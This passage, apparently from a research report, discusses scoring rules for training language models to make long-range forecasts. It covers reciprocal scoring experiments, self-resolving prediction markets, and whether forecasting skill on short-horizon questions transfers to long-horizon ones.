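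Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But large teams don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. If the other team's median will be 60%, a forecaster who correctly puts the probability at 20% will score best by reporting 60%. Copies of one language model are especially likely to share mistakes.

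Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people and ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

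| Prizes based on | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two accuracy groups did about equally well on their middle estimates (p = 0.40). The group scored on outcomes did slightly better when the researchers also counted the high and low estimates that people gave to express their uncertainty (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they expect to be accurate. But the panel had an excellent record on short-term questions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong or when nobody has a record on the kind of question being asked.

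### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, arrange forecasters in a sequence. Each sees all the earlier reports and adds a new one, after which the market may end at random. The final report, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from m to p earns

r log(p/m) + (1 − r) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

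The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little new evidence arrives after them. A forecaster's best report is the expected value of r, which equals their own credence if everyone else is honest and enough forecasters with independent evidence follow. The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them rationally.

A forecaster can score better by lying when too little evidence arrives later. In one of the paper's examples, the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence supports either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing and believes whatever the first one reports. If the first forecaster believes the probability is 49%, reporting it honestly scores −0.693. Reporting 99% gets a better score, −0.055, because the second forecaster then agrees with an extreme number.

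If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report, so all payments based on the final report are zero. This discourages lazy agreement but doesn't remove shared errors, because a forecaster who is right is rewarded only if the others come to agree. For example, a forecaster who correctly moves the market from 60% to 20% loses 0.38 if later forecasters return it to 60%, but gains 0.33 if they are persuaded and it ends at 20%.

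*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical, calling a market that resolves on its own price a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected it to resolve on the actual replication results, so it doesn't show that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues present only theory and call for experiments.

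The table compares the rewards when a forecaster has found evidence that lowers its credence to 20%, while the judge, the market and the other forecasters are all at 60%.

| Target for the reward | Best report |
|---|---|
| The outcome | 20% |
| A judge's probability | 60% |
| Today's market price | 60% |
| A later market price | Near 20% if traders will have the evidence by then, otherwise near 60% |
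| The model's next forecast, in a chain that ends with the outcome | 20%, if its later forecasts will use the evidence |
| The other team's median | 60%, unless that team is likely to find the evidence |
| The final report in a self-resolving market | Near 20% if later forecasters accept the evidence, otherwise near 60% |

### Whether short-range skill carries over

These substitutes would be unnecessary if training on questions that resolve soon also made a model good at those that resolve late. Some of the earlier results are encouraging, but none tests this directly. OpenForecaster's long-range forecasts became more consistent with each other after training, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong. AlphaBet's use of several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but its training included forecasts at those distances. Turtel and colleagues mixed short and long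 horizons in every batch when training the *Future-as-Label* model, so its overall scores don't show whether skill transfers from one to the other.

Some of what a model learns from short questions could make its forecasts on long ones worse. For example, the models in the comparison of five scoring rules had apparently learned that the events in news questions usually don't happen. If a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, it has a 22% chance of falling within a year and a 70% chance within five years. A model that had learned to give low probabilities without accounting for the time available would do well on the one-month question and badly on the five-year one. Other skills, such as checking sources or combining probabilities, should depend less on the time horizon.

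Human forecasters face a similar problem. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) points out that feedback on existential risk forecasts is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It recommends also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments, including by reciprocal scoring. Such tests can show who understands other experts' views, but not whether those views are right.

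Developers could use an existing model to test whether training on short-range questions improves longer-range forecasts. They could train Qwen3, released in April 2025, on one-month questions that resolved by the end of August 2025. The trained and untrained versions would then forecast events one, three, six and twelve months after September 1, all of which have now resolved. The developers would need to hide later information, as in any backtest, and compare both versions with a baseline that uses only how often such events happen within each period. If the benefit of training shrank steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead, that would be a reason not to rely on short-range training for questions about 2050. A benefit that lasted at twelve months would be encouraging, but a year is much shorter than the decades that some of these questions cover.
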